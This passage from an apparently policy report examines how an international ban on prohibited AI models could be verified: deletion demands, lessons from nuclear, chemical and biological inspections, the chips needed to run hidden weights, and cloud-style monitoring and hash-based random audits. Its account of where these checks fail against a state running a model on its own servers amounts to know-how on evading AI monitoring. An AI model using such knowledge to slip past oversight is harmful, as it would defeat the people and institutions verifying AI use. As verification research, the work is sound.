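A company's sworn statement is credible because a court can punish whoever signs a false one. That threat would not work in a state that shelters a violator, because the state controls its own courts. The wording of the American orders would be easier to adopt internationally. The phrase "in whole or in part" covers fine-tuned versions and successors as well as the original model. The Everalbum order also let the company keep material that the law required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit, if it told the FTC what it was keeping and why. An international demand would need a similar clause, because investigators would probably want to study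 a prohibited model before its owner destroyed it.

### What a deletion demand still gains

Even a violator that only pretends to comply has to remove the model from ordinary servers and backups, where many employees could reach it. This doesn't limit the copy it hides, but it leaves fewer places from which the weights could leak or be stolen, which is valuable if a public release would be worse than the violator's own use. To keep using the model, the violator must also run it where inspectors and most of its own staff won't notice.

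A formal declaration of deletion is useful because a single witness can refute it. Scher and colleagues include protections for whistleblowers in the MIRI draft, partly because intelligence services may miss secret projects and partly because the risk of exposure deters such projects. Scher and Thiergart judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready within a year, while most of the technical measures they review need several years. They suggest offering whistleblowers asylum and reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and holding interviews on neutral ground.

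How much whistleblowers help depends on how many people know about a hidden copy of the model. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. A secret shared by 50 people then has about a 40% chance of coming out within a year, against 5% for one shared by five. Five people could easily hide a drive containing the model, but using it for weapons design or AI research would probably involve many more. Whistleblowers are therefore a greater threat to a violator that uses its hidden copy than to one that only keeps it.

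A promise to delete also gives inspectors a legal basis for their work. The MIRI draft already provides for challenge inspections, but its article on training contains no duty to delete. A separate commitment could add that duty and borrow the follow-up terms of the Everalbum order, which include records on request and interviews for years afterwards. It would also make a later breach easier to prove. Once a state has declared a model destroyed, any surviving copy is a violation, and nobody has to establish where or when the model was trained. Before deletion, inspectors could record a few thousand of the weights and the model's answers to a set of test questions. That should be enough to recognise an undisguised copy but far too little to rebuild the model.

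Demanding deletion can backfire if other states set the wrong condition for lifting sanctions. If they require proof of deletion, even an honest violator has little reason to comply, because deletion can't be proved and the sanctions would never be lifted. If they accept a signed assurance, a dishonest violator can get relief and keep the model. It would be safer to tie relief to steps that inspectors can check, such as surrendering chips, opening sites and making staff available for interviews. Surrendering chips would also limit what the violator could do with any copy it had kept.

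## What happened when inspectors checked weapons programmes that had already succeeded

Weapons inspectors have several times arrived after a state had already built what a treaty forbade. Their task was much like verifying that a model has been deleted. They had to check that everything the state declared existed as described, which was usually the easier part, and judge whether the declaration was complete. A violator who kept a hidden copy of a model's weights would have to deceive inspectors about completeness.

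### How nuclear accounting tests completeness

Nuclear inspectors can test completeness because nobody can make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, out of nothing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the standard equation for one site over one period:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the stock at the beginning plus what came in, minus what went out and the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If inspectors find 512 kg, 8 kg are unaccounted for. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one weapon. Critics think a bomb could need much less.

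Counts of items such as sealed fuel rods should match the records exactly. Measurements of gases, liquids and powders rarely do, because instruments are imprecise and some material stays in the pipes, so inspectors have to decide how large a discrepancy is suspicious.

Inspectors can apply the same arithmetic to a programme's whole history. All the uranium that ever entered an enrichment plant must be in the enriched product, in the depleted waste or among known losses. If the declared amounts add up to less than what went in, some uranium is missing from the declaration, even if inspectors don't know where it is.

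### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa completed its first nuclear device in November 1979 and had six by the time it stopped production in November 1989, plus the uranium core for a seventh. In February 1990 the president ordered their destruction. Workers had melted down all the weapons uranium by 6 September 1991, and the government didn't mention the bombs when the country's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later.

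An inspector recalled in an interview for PNNL, an American government laboratory, that South Africa presented hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium, stored as ingots in a safe, as its opening inventory. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the inspectors immediately suspected that the metal came from weapons, but the IAEA report *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) records no evidence of undeclared material or sites. Acting on a tip, the team had visited a military site in the Kalahari desert and found no sign of nuclear testing. South Africa had never exploded a device there, but it had drilled two test shafts, which the report doesn't mention.

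The uranium accounts were useful even though the inspectors didn't officially know what the uranium had been for. At first the accounts didn't balance, partly because the main enrichment plant's managers had considered depleted uranium nearly worthless and hadn't measured it carefully. An invented example shows why that matters. A plant takes in 200 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 1,420 kg of uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. Nearly all the metal comes out as depleted waste. If the operator's figure for the percentage of uranium-235 in the waste is off by 0.02 points, the balance is off by 40 kg, and the IAEA assumes that 25 kg is enough for a bomb.

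The inspectors narrowed the gap by going through thousands of operating records. Electricity bills helped by showing when the plant had been running. Inspection rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but South Africa still had many from the mid-1970s. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the plant could not have produced noticeably more weapons-grade uranium than South Africa had declared.

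On 24 March 1993 South Africa's president told parliament about the nuclear bombs, one day after officials had finished destroying most of the programme's classified documents. Inspectors matched serial numbers on surviving parts with log books, but nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device. In August 1994 the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that all six weapons and the unfinished seventh had been dismantled, according to South African History Online.

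One of the inspectors' criteria for destruction was that restoring an item could be no faster or cheaper than building a new one. A violator that wipes its servers but keeps one backup of the model would not meet that criterion, because restoring the backup is faster and cheaper than training the model again.

### North Korea and Iraq

The first IAEA inspections in North Korea, in 1992, found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, as Baker recounts. A deal in 1994 froze its main reactor for eight years. North Korea then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most states to acquire nuclear weapons, and tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other states had known for fourteen years that its plutonium accounts were false, so slow detection can't explain the failure to stop the programme. Since the test, they have mostly tried to contain the arsenal with sanctions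 to slow its growth, missile defences and the threat of retaliation.

When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had chemical and biological weapons but had not finished a nuclear one. It denied having the biological weapons. United Nations (UN) inspectors uncovered the biological programme partly by checking what Iraq had done with its imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes and could not explain what had happened to some 17 tonnes. It admitted producing biological agents in July 1995, but admitted putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected that August.

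Iraq also destroyed much of its chemical and biological stock but could not later prove it, because it had done so secretly in 1991 and kept few records. The missing proof was among the stated grounds for the American-led invasion of 2003. Searchers then found no stockpiles, but they did find a vial of live botulinum bacteria that a scientist had kept at home for years. For twelve years, suspicion had centred on large stocks that no longer existed, and inspectors had missed the vial, from which Iraq could have grown a new supply.

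### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Most of that stock left the country in 2014 to be destroyed, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. This put a large stock out of reach of both the government and armed groups, but Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

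The inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014. They raised 26 issues, of which only seven had been resolved by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). They couldn't confirm their doubts until President Assad's government fell in December 2024 and its successor let them in. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the inspectors now suspect there are more than 100 others. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that these included the type of rocket used at Ghouta.

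In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. Syria's new government has good reason to help and has handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. Yet its ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration to be possible. Evidence has also disappeared from a site near Aleppo, where 75 undeclared cylinders went missing after Syria had reported them to the inspectors.

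So even willing officials may not be able to reconstruct what their predecessors hid. Outside pressure is also hard to organise while a violator has powerful friends. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), a study of inspection rules in 33 arms control treaties, notes that states tend not to request challenge inspections of a country that a great power protects. It suggests that unusual computing activity should trigger AI inspections automatically. That would help inspectors find a training run, but not a stored copy of the weights, because storage involves no unusual computing activity.

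### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest of these hidden programmes after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such work but had no inspectorate when it took effect in 1975. The government expanded its work on anthrax, plague and smallpox behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. In 1979 an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. The government blamed tainted meat, and outsiders argued for years about whether to believe it.

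The decisive evidence came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme's scale. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, the same year President Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed. American and British teams visited several civilian sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories. Nobody outside Russia has been able to confirm that it destroyed every culture.

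Inspectors could not have settled the matter by measuring stocks. Bacteria multiply, so the quantity in a freezer doesn't show how much a laboratory once made or could make next month. Inspecting the equipment isn't much help either, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, drawing on earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe.

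### What chips and electricity can show

Copying weights uses nothing up, so inspectors can't do a material balance on them, but they can do one on the computing power that produced them, because a known number of chips can do only so much work in a year. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, 10,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10^26 operations a year. The operations used by declared jobs and those forgone in idle time should add up to that total. Inspectors can check this independently against the site's electricity use, as they did in South Africa.

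The check is much better at finding large runs than small ones. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would take about a third of the cluster's annual capacity and would be hard to disguise. A run of 10^24, the smallest that the draft prohibits, would take 0.3%. If the logs are off by 1%, three such runs could go unnoticed. Even with perfect accounts, inspectors would learn only that someone had trained a model and roughly how large the run was, not how many copies exist or who has them.

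Chips can be counted, so the number made should equal the number in use plus the number scrapped, but checking this requires unbroken monitoring. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and other equipment in June 2022, and the IAEA (2025) says it will not be possible to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) Iran has made. A similar gap in monitoring chip factories could leave the number of chips uncertain for as long as the chips last.

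Military action can also leave gaps in inspectors' records. Iran is not known to have built a bomb, but before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. In November 2025, PBS reported that inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for five months. They still lacked knowledge of it in September 2026, according to Channel 8's *Grossi* (2026). They know how much uranium to look for, but not where it is. After a strike on a data centre, inspectors would not even know how many copies of a model to look for.

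### Which case a hidden model most resembles

| Case | What the state hid | What exposed it | Could a small remnant restore the whole? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | Six nuclear weapons, already dismantled | The government's own announcement | No |
| North Korea | Plutonium production | Material accounting | No |
| Iraq | Biological weapons | Import accounts and a defector | Yes, from live cultures |
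| Syria | Chemical munitions and sites | A change of government | No |
| Soviet Union | Biological weapons | Defectors | Yes, from live cultures |

A hidden model most closely resembles the two biological programmes. Like a bacterial culture, it fits in a tiny space, the violator can multiply it at will, and the equipment for using it has many lawful purposes. Copying weights is even easier than growing bacteria, and the copies are exact. A model also shares the main weakness of biological programmes, because it can do nothing without staff and chips, just as a culture in a freezer harms nobody until people and equipment turn it into something usable.

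Tens of thousands of people kept the Soviet biological weapons programme secret well enough for it to run for about fifteen years after the ban. But that programme had many potential defectors, and a small team using a hidden model might never include one like Vladimir Pasechnik.

South Africa is the best precedent for a state that has sincerely decided to give up what it built. It let inspectors go wherever they asked, and they still needed nearly three years to finish their checks. Without uranium accounts, they would have had to rely much more on the government's word.

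### What so few cases can support

Baker's review of nuclear verification is fairly encouraging. The strongest inspection systems have had no known major failure, and no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under the IAEA's full safeguards. But the agency's older agreements covered only declared facilities, and under them it missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Later agreements let inspectors visit undeclared sites, but only Iran has seriously tested them. The agency also depends on national intelligence services for tips about where to look.

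Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI training need not be harder than what nuclear inspectors have already done. This applies to training on thousands of specialised chips. A finished model is more like an undeclared nuclear site, with much less for a satellite or a spy to notice.

The record is also biased, because it leaves out programmes that stayed hidden. Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear programmes remain secret. States that want weapons for deterrence or prestige have to let others know about them, and new leaders often reveal what their predecessors did. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a violator that uses its model for research or espionage gains nothing by announcing it. The second depends on events that inspectors can't control. In four of the five cases here, the full story came out only after a defection,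 a lost war, or a change of government or policy. The five cases show that concealment can last for decades and that cooperation makes late verification far easier, but they can't show how often concealment succeeds.

### Why better monitoring can be harder to accept

Daley argues that closer monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have given assurance but also opportunities to spy, and the treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspecting. With AI, records of chip use could expose a laboratory's research schedule or a country's military capacity, and with better analysis inspectors can learn more from the same records. The inspected state therefore offers less data, the other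 side becomes less certain and asks for more, and the fear of spying grows.

Searching for a finished model would expose more secrets than checking a training run. Inspectors need records from chips to check a run, and engineers may find ways to reveal only whether the run was legal. Inspectors looking for hidden weights would have to examine drives of every kind, including those with military and commercial secrets. South Africa could be this open with inspectors because it had given up the programme it was showing them.

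Daley also writes that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Detection at that point is too late for prevention, but the information can stay useful for a long time. The OPCW's doubts about Syria didn't stop the 2017 sarin attack, but they justified suspending some of Syria's treaty rights in 2021. When a cooperative government took over, the inspectors already had a list of unanswered questions to start from.

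## How much hardware a finished model needs to run

The violator needs chips to run a hidden model, and other states may be able to take most of those chips away. The benefit of doing so depends on the minimum hardware needed to run the model and on how much more work each additional chip makes possible.

### Memory sets the minimum

A chip has to fetch a weight from memory before it can compute with it, so a violator that wants useful speed needs enough fast memory for the whole model. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 375 billion weights and takes up 758 GB, or about two bytes per weight. Developers can save space by rounding the weights. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Most use only about half a byte each, so the files take up about 1.56 TB, according to the chip maker AMD.

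The model also needs memory for its working context, which is everything it has read and written so far on the current job. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they store some intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. How much memory this takes depends heavily on the model's design. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) reports that lengthening the context from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 took 1.1 GiB more memory for one model and 48.8 GiB more for another (a GiB is about 7% larger than a GB).

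Each concurrent job needs memory for its own context. *LIMINAL* (2025) puts the memory for serving 32 users of Llama 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, at 881 GB if each has 64,000 tokens of context and at 1.4 TB if each has 128,000. Each additional 64,000 tokens therefore takes about 16 GB per user.

Even fast memory isn't strictly necessary. Li (2026), in *DeepInfer-Mac*, ran a compressed version of a model with almost 750 billion weights on a MacBook Air laptop with 24 GB of memory. It was a mixture-of-experts model, in which most of the weights sit in separate blocks and only a few blocks are active for any one token. Li kept the weights used for every token in memory and read the others from the laptop's drive when they were needed. The model generated between 0.21 and 0.72 tokens a second, or at most about 62,000 a day, and Li did not measure how much the compression reduced its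 ability. Limits on AI chips therefore could not completely stop a violator from running such a model, but they could make it extremely slow.

### What sets the output

A model first reads the whole prompt in parallel, at a speed limited by the chips' arithmetic. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips have to read the weights and the context from memory again for every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) both explain that writing speed therefore depends mainly on how fast data can move from memory. In one of the desktop tests, a model read 13,029 tokens in 17 seconds and then took almost ten minutes to write 19,219.

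For a single request, therefore,

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

The same chips can produce many more tokens in total by running several requests together, because one pass through the weights adds a token to every request, but each request then runs more slowly. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked through this trade-off for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A thousand of the inference chips that Dean expected for 2027 could run 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. The faster arrangement produces about a fifteenth as many tokens in total.

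Dean counts every parallel request as a copy, since each can work on a different task. By this count, one set of weights in memory can support many copies, and a violator with the minimum hardware could run more than one.

### From 100,000 chips to sixteen

The MIRI draft lets a cluster go unmonitored if it has no more computing power than 16 H100s and no more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to prevent people from illegally training models across many small clusters, but it also restricts which models a small cluster can run quickly.

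A 1 TB model, the size Barnett gives for the leading open models, fits on a cluster of sixteen H100s with 280 GB to spare. If each request needs 16 GB for context, the cluster can handle 17 at once. Dean puts an H100's memory bandwidth at about 3.6 TB a second, so the cluster can read 57.6 TB a second. To generate one token for every request, it must read 1 TB of weights and 272 GB of context, which it can do about 45 times a second. At that rate, it could generate about 66 million tokens a day.

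A training cluster of 100,000 H100s could hold 6,250 such sets of weights and handle about 106,000 requests. If other states disabled that cluster and the violator had only sixteen chips elsewhere, its capacity would fall by 99.98%. Denying computing power can therefore cut the number of running copies by orders of magnitude, but not to zero unless other states find every small cluster.

This calculation leaves out a lot. Real systems don't reach the full speed their memory allows. The calculation also assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, whereas Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. A large cluster also doesn't need a separate set of weights for every sixteen chips. If 64 chips shared one set, they would have room for 257 requests instead of 68, so losing the large cluster would probably reduce the violator's capacity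 by even more than the chip count implies.

The most important assumption is that the violator has only one hidden cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a hundred such clusters would have cost $50 million, which is little for a state. The draft forbids owners from networking small clusters into a larger one, but clusters working on separate requests don't need a fast connection to each other. If the violator had a hundred of them in different buildings, losing its main cluster would cut its capacity by about 98% instead, and it could still handle 1,700 requests at once.

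The model might also be too big for an unmonitored cluster. Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model could very likely run on one, but the published form of Kimi K3 wouldn't fit in such a cluster's memory. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes running it on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, each holding about 103 GB of weights, which is more than the older H100 can hold. AMD needed only eight of its own MI355X chips, but any cluster that keeps 1.56 TB of weights in chip memory exceeds the draft's limit and would have to be at a monitored site.

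Compression could bring K3 back under the limit. *GSQ* (2026) reports shrinking most of the weights of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, from four bits each to two. The smaller version did about as well as the original or better on tests of mathematics and programming, but worse on a test of advanced science. The researchers attribute this partly to tuning the compression on text that was mostly mathematics and code. When they compressed a later model using more varied text, the gap in science was much smaller. If K3 could be compressed the same way, its weights would take up about 0.8 TB.

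### How many workers the chips could replace

Token counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens are equivalent to a person's work. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks its models could already do.

Epoch first estimated the number of tokens per day. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for running models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that is roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate calculation from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch settled on a median of 19 trillion.

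Epoch then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens would equal 80 million workers. The second accounts for the fact that a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. In tests by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A working day would therefore take 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches, Epoch estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million.

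An older method compares the chips with the human brain. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, the same hardware could run only about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of Epoch's median. Nobody knows how many operations a brain performs to within a factor of ten, so estimates based on the METR tasks seem more reliable, at least for software. But those estimates still span a tenfold range, and a prohibited model might need far fewer tokens than GPT-5 did.

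The table applies the METR conversion to the invented 1 TB model, with Li's laptop for comparison.

| Hardware | Parallel requests | Tokens a day | Digital workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li's laptop (a different model) | 1 | 18,000–62,000 | Less than 0.1 |
| One cluster of 16 H100s | 17 | 66 million | 8–80 |
| A hundred such clusters | 1,700 | 6.6 billion | 800–8,000 |
| 100,000 H100s | 106,000 | 410 billion | 50,000–500,000 |

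Epoch's figures imply roughly ten times as many tokens per chip, mainly because Epoch assumes that GPT-5 uses only 50 billion to 300 billion weights for each token. If a violator's model used similarly few weights per token, the figures in the lower three rows would be correspondingly higher. The ratios between those rows would stay the same, so other states would still cut the violator's output by the same proportion by taking chips away.

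OpenAI has since acquired much more hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about half of which ran models for users during that year. At the October ratio, that half would support about 13 million workers. The hardware estimate starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power that OpenAI disclosed, and a separate calculation from its spending gives almost the same answer. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000.

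Together these five companies had about 6 million H100-equivalents. Around 16 million were in operation worldwide, or 12 million if new chips take longer to install, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At least half of the world's AI computing power was therefore probably outside the leading laboratories, some of it in rented cloud servers and social media recommendation systems. A state whose main AI laboratory lost its cluster could requisition such chips. Other states trying to deny it computing power would have to consider all the AI chips on its territory, including those never used to train a language model.

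These totals are also a rougher guide to running models than to training them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their rated speed at 8-bit operations. Generating text depends more on memory bandwidth, which doesn't always improve at the same rate as that speed.

Dean's chip forecast has held up fairly well so far. Dean predicted that the world would have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. The forecast of how companies would use them is still untested. Dean expected the leading company to run 300,000 copies of its model as AI researchers in early 2027, and 600,000 by the end of that year, using only 6% of its computing power.

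### Harms that need scale and harms that do not

Taking away 99.98% of a violator's computing power would prevent some harms almost completely but hardly affect others. Suppose a violator wants its model to break into 100,000 organisations, and each break-in takes 10 million tokens, for a total of a trillion. The 100,000-chip cluster could produce them in two and a half days, but sixteen chips would take more than 41 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

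Suppose the violator wants one weapon design, and the model needs a billion tokens to produce it. That is equivalent to between half a year and five years of one expert's work under the METR conversion. Sixteen chips could generate those tokens in about fifteen days. Losing the large cluster would therefore delay the violator by about two weeks, which might not matter if building the weapon took a year. Denial is a poor substitute for preventing the design, but it can still help if the delay gives other states time to find the hidden chips or prepare a defence.

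Automated AI research is one of the harms that need scale. Epoch estimates that the leading AI laboratories employ about 10,000 people, so the 8 to 80 digital workers on a sixteen-chip cluster would add less than 1% to a workforce of that size. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Dean expected the leading company to use 35% of its computing power for experiments by late 2027, about six times as much as for running its AI researchers. A violator reduced to small clusters would lose most of its digital workers and most of its capacity for experiments. A few exceptionally good ideas might still help it a great deal, especially if it could test them on chips it was allowed to use.

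Denying chips would limit the damage from some cyberattacks but not others. Breaking into many different networks takes separate work on each one, so the number of copies of the model limits the damage. Finding a flaw in a program that millions of people use may also require a long search, which a lack of chips would slow. But once the violator has written the code to exploit that flaw, ordinary computers can run it without the model, so denying chips would not limit how far the attack could spread.

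The formula for total harm therefore shouldn't always multiply N by a fixed amount of harm per copy. When the harm comes from a single design or a single flaw, it depends on the total number of tokens the violator can produce before somebody stops it. A small cluster takes longer than a large one to reach the same total.

### Spending more on each problem

So far the calculation has treated each copy as equally capable, however much hardware the violator has left. But Ord's rule of thumb implies that a model can do harder things when its owner uses more computation on one problem. The model can reason for longer before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best one. Making many attempts works particularly well when a computer can check the results, for example by testing whether an attack on a program succeeds.

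Suppose a model finds a certain kind of flaw once in a thousand attempts, and each attempt is one request that runs for a day. The 16-chip cluster makes 17 attempts a day, so it would need about two months on average to find one. The 100,000-chip cluster would probably find around a hundred on the first day. If the model finds a harder kind of flaw only once in a million attempts, the large cluster would need nine or ten days on average and the small one about 160 years. Both clusters run the same weights, but in practice only the owner of the large one can use the model to find the harder flaw.

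Denying chips to a violator is therefore more effective than the reduction in the number of copies alone would indicate, because it also takes away the most difficult uses. Test results can also exaggerate what a violator with few chips could do. Kimi K3 has three settings for how much it thinks, and all the scores that Moonshot published for it come from the highest. Someone judging the danger of a hidden model would want to know how it performs with the amount of computation available to its owner.

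Extra computation helps less when answers are hard to check. A violator could use a large cluster to generate many weapon designs, but if each needs months of laboratory tests, the violator may be unable to tell the one good design from the others. Losing the cluster would then be less of a setback.

### Falling costs and growing models

The amount of work sixteen chips can do can also grow. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch. At that rate, computing power that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost around $230,000 three years later, and it would fit in fewer chips, which are easier to hide. Better software and compression can also let a violator do more with the chips it already has. Dean expected the leading company's best model to shrink from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027 while becoming more capable, though this is one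 of the more speculative parts of the forecast.

But the most capable models haven't become easier to run. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, had 671 billion weights, less than a quarter as many as Kimi K3. R1 was famously cheap, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3 was not priced as a discount alternative to its American rivals. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with the $10 that Epoch used for GPT-5. The price of renting AI chips also rose by about 30% in early 2026 because of high demand.

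The hardware needed for a given level of ability falls over time, but developers more than use up the savings by building larger models. A violator that wants to stay ahead of everyone else therefore needs ever more chips, so denying it chips remains a serious obstacle. But a violator that needs only the abilities its prohibited model had when training ended can wait until they require less hardware.

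A fixed limit on unmonitored clusters constrains the second kind of violator less every year. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would still have 640 GB of memory, enough for a model with a trillion weights at four bits each.

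## Whether outsiders can monitor or restrict the running of a model

Other states could let a violator keep its chips on condition that outsiders can check which models run on them. The violator could still use the chips for ordinary work, which might make the condition easier to accept. But the outsiders would have to tell one model from another inside buildings they don't control.

### What cloud companies already offer

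Companies that sell access to AI models already count, log and limit their customers' use, mostly for billing and to prevent abuse. *Beyond Training* examines whether governments could use the same tools. It covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring (such as counting the tokens each customer uses), seven for verification (such as signed records of what a model did) and seven for enforcement (such as suspending an account). It rates their readiness based on documentation that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published by May 2026.

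The survey gives fifteen of the twenty mechanisms its top rating, "currently deployable". Two more could be ready in two or three years, two need five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. The top rating means only that a major provider already sells a product that the mechanism could be based on, so the survey separately rates how well each mechanism would hold up against different opponents. The table shows how many mechanisms the survey considers adequate against two of these opponents.

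| Opponent's resources | A customer who misuses the model | An operator that runs the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| State-level | 3 | 0 |

A state that violates the prohibition can run a model on its own servers, where no cloud company can count tokens, filter answers or close the account. Seventeen of the mechanisms are inadequate against such a state, and three are partly effective. Two of those three depend on cryptography, which a state might defeat by compromising the keys. The third is rate limiting, which is partly effective because a state would still need commercial platforms to offer its model on a large scale, though not to use it internally.

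The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty readiness ratings, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The standard measure of agreement was 0.74 out of 1, but with so few ratings, changing one would move it by about 0.13. Nobody rechecked the ratings of performance against opponents, which matter more here. The author searched the companies' documents by keyword rather than reading them in full.

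The survey's zero is still plausible, because it follows mainly from who owns the servers. But it applies only to products that exist or nearly exist. The survey gives lower ratings to cryptographic proofs and certificates for individual answers because no company sells them, so it doesn't show what equipment built for a treaty could do.

### How an outsider could check declared chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into four parts: confirming that the owner of the chips ran what it declared, that the declared work was allowed, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the owner has no undeclared chips. Because a violator would cheat wherever it was least likely to be caught, the system is about as good as its weakest part.

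Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes random audits that would cover the first three parts. The paper is a working draft from MIRI. Applied to a list of approved models, the procedure would work like this:

1. The owner registers a hash of each model that it has permission to run, including models for internal use only.
2. Inspectors divide the site into groups of perhaps a few hundred chips, and each group can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
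3. A device on each cable, called a network tap, computes hashes of everything that passes. The verifier receives the hashes, and the data stay with the owner.
4. The owner keeps the data, or a way to reproduce them, and records which model and settings produced each answer.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must bring the matching data to a sealed room on the site.
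6. At least three separate computer systems in that room, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, run the same request again and compare the results with the record.
7. If the systems agree, they release a short verdict, and the owner can see everything that leaves the room.

Suppose a violator runs the prohibited model and records its answers as the work of an approved one. When the audit computers give the same request to the approved model, the results won't match. If the violator can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the audit. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so future methods could detect a violation that current ones miss.

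The audits depend on repeating a computation exactly. Computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so the same model can give slightly different results on different equipment. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced results to the last bit by imitating several types of Nvidia chip in software. The owner has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it split the model across chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment. The software that imitates the chips is still a proof of concept, and nobody has optimised it for speed.

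If a share p of the requests breaks the rules and the verifier checks n of them, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 1% of requests. It needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance of catching one that affects 0.1%. The number of checks doesn't depend on how many chips the site has, so the largest data centres need the fewest checks per chip.

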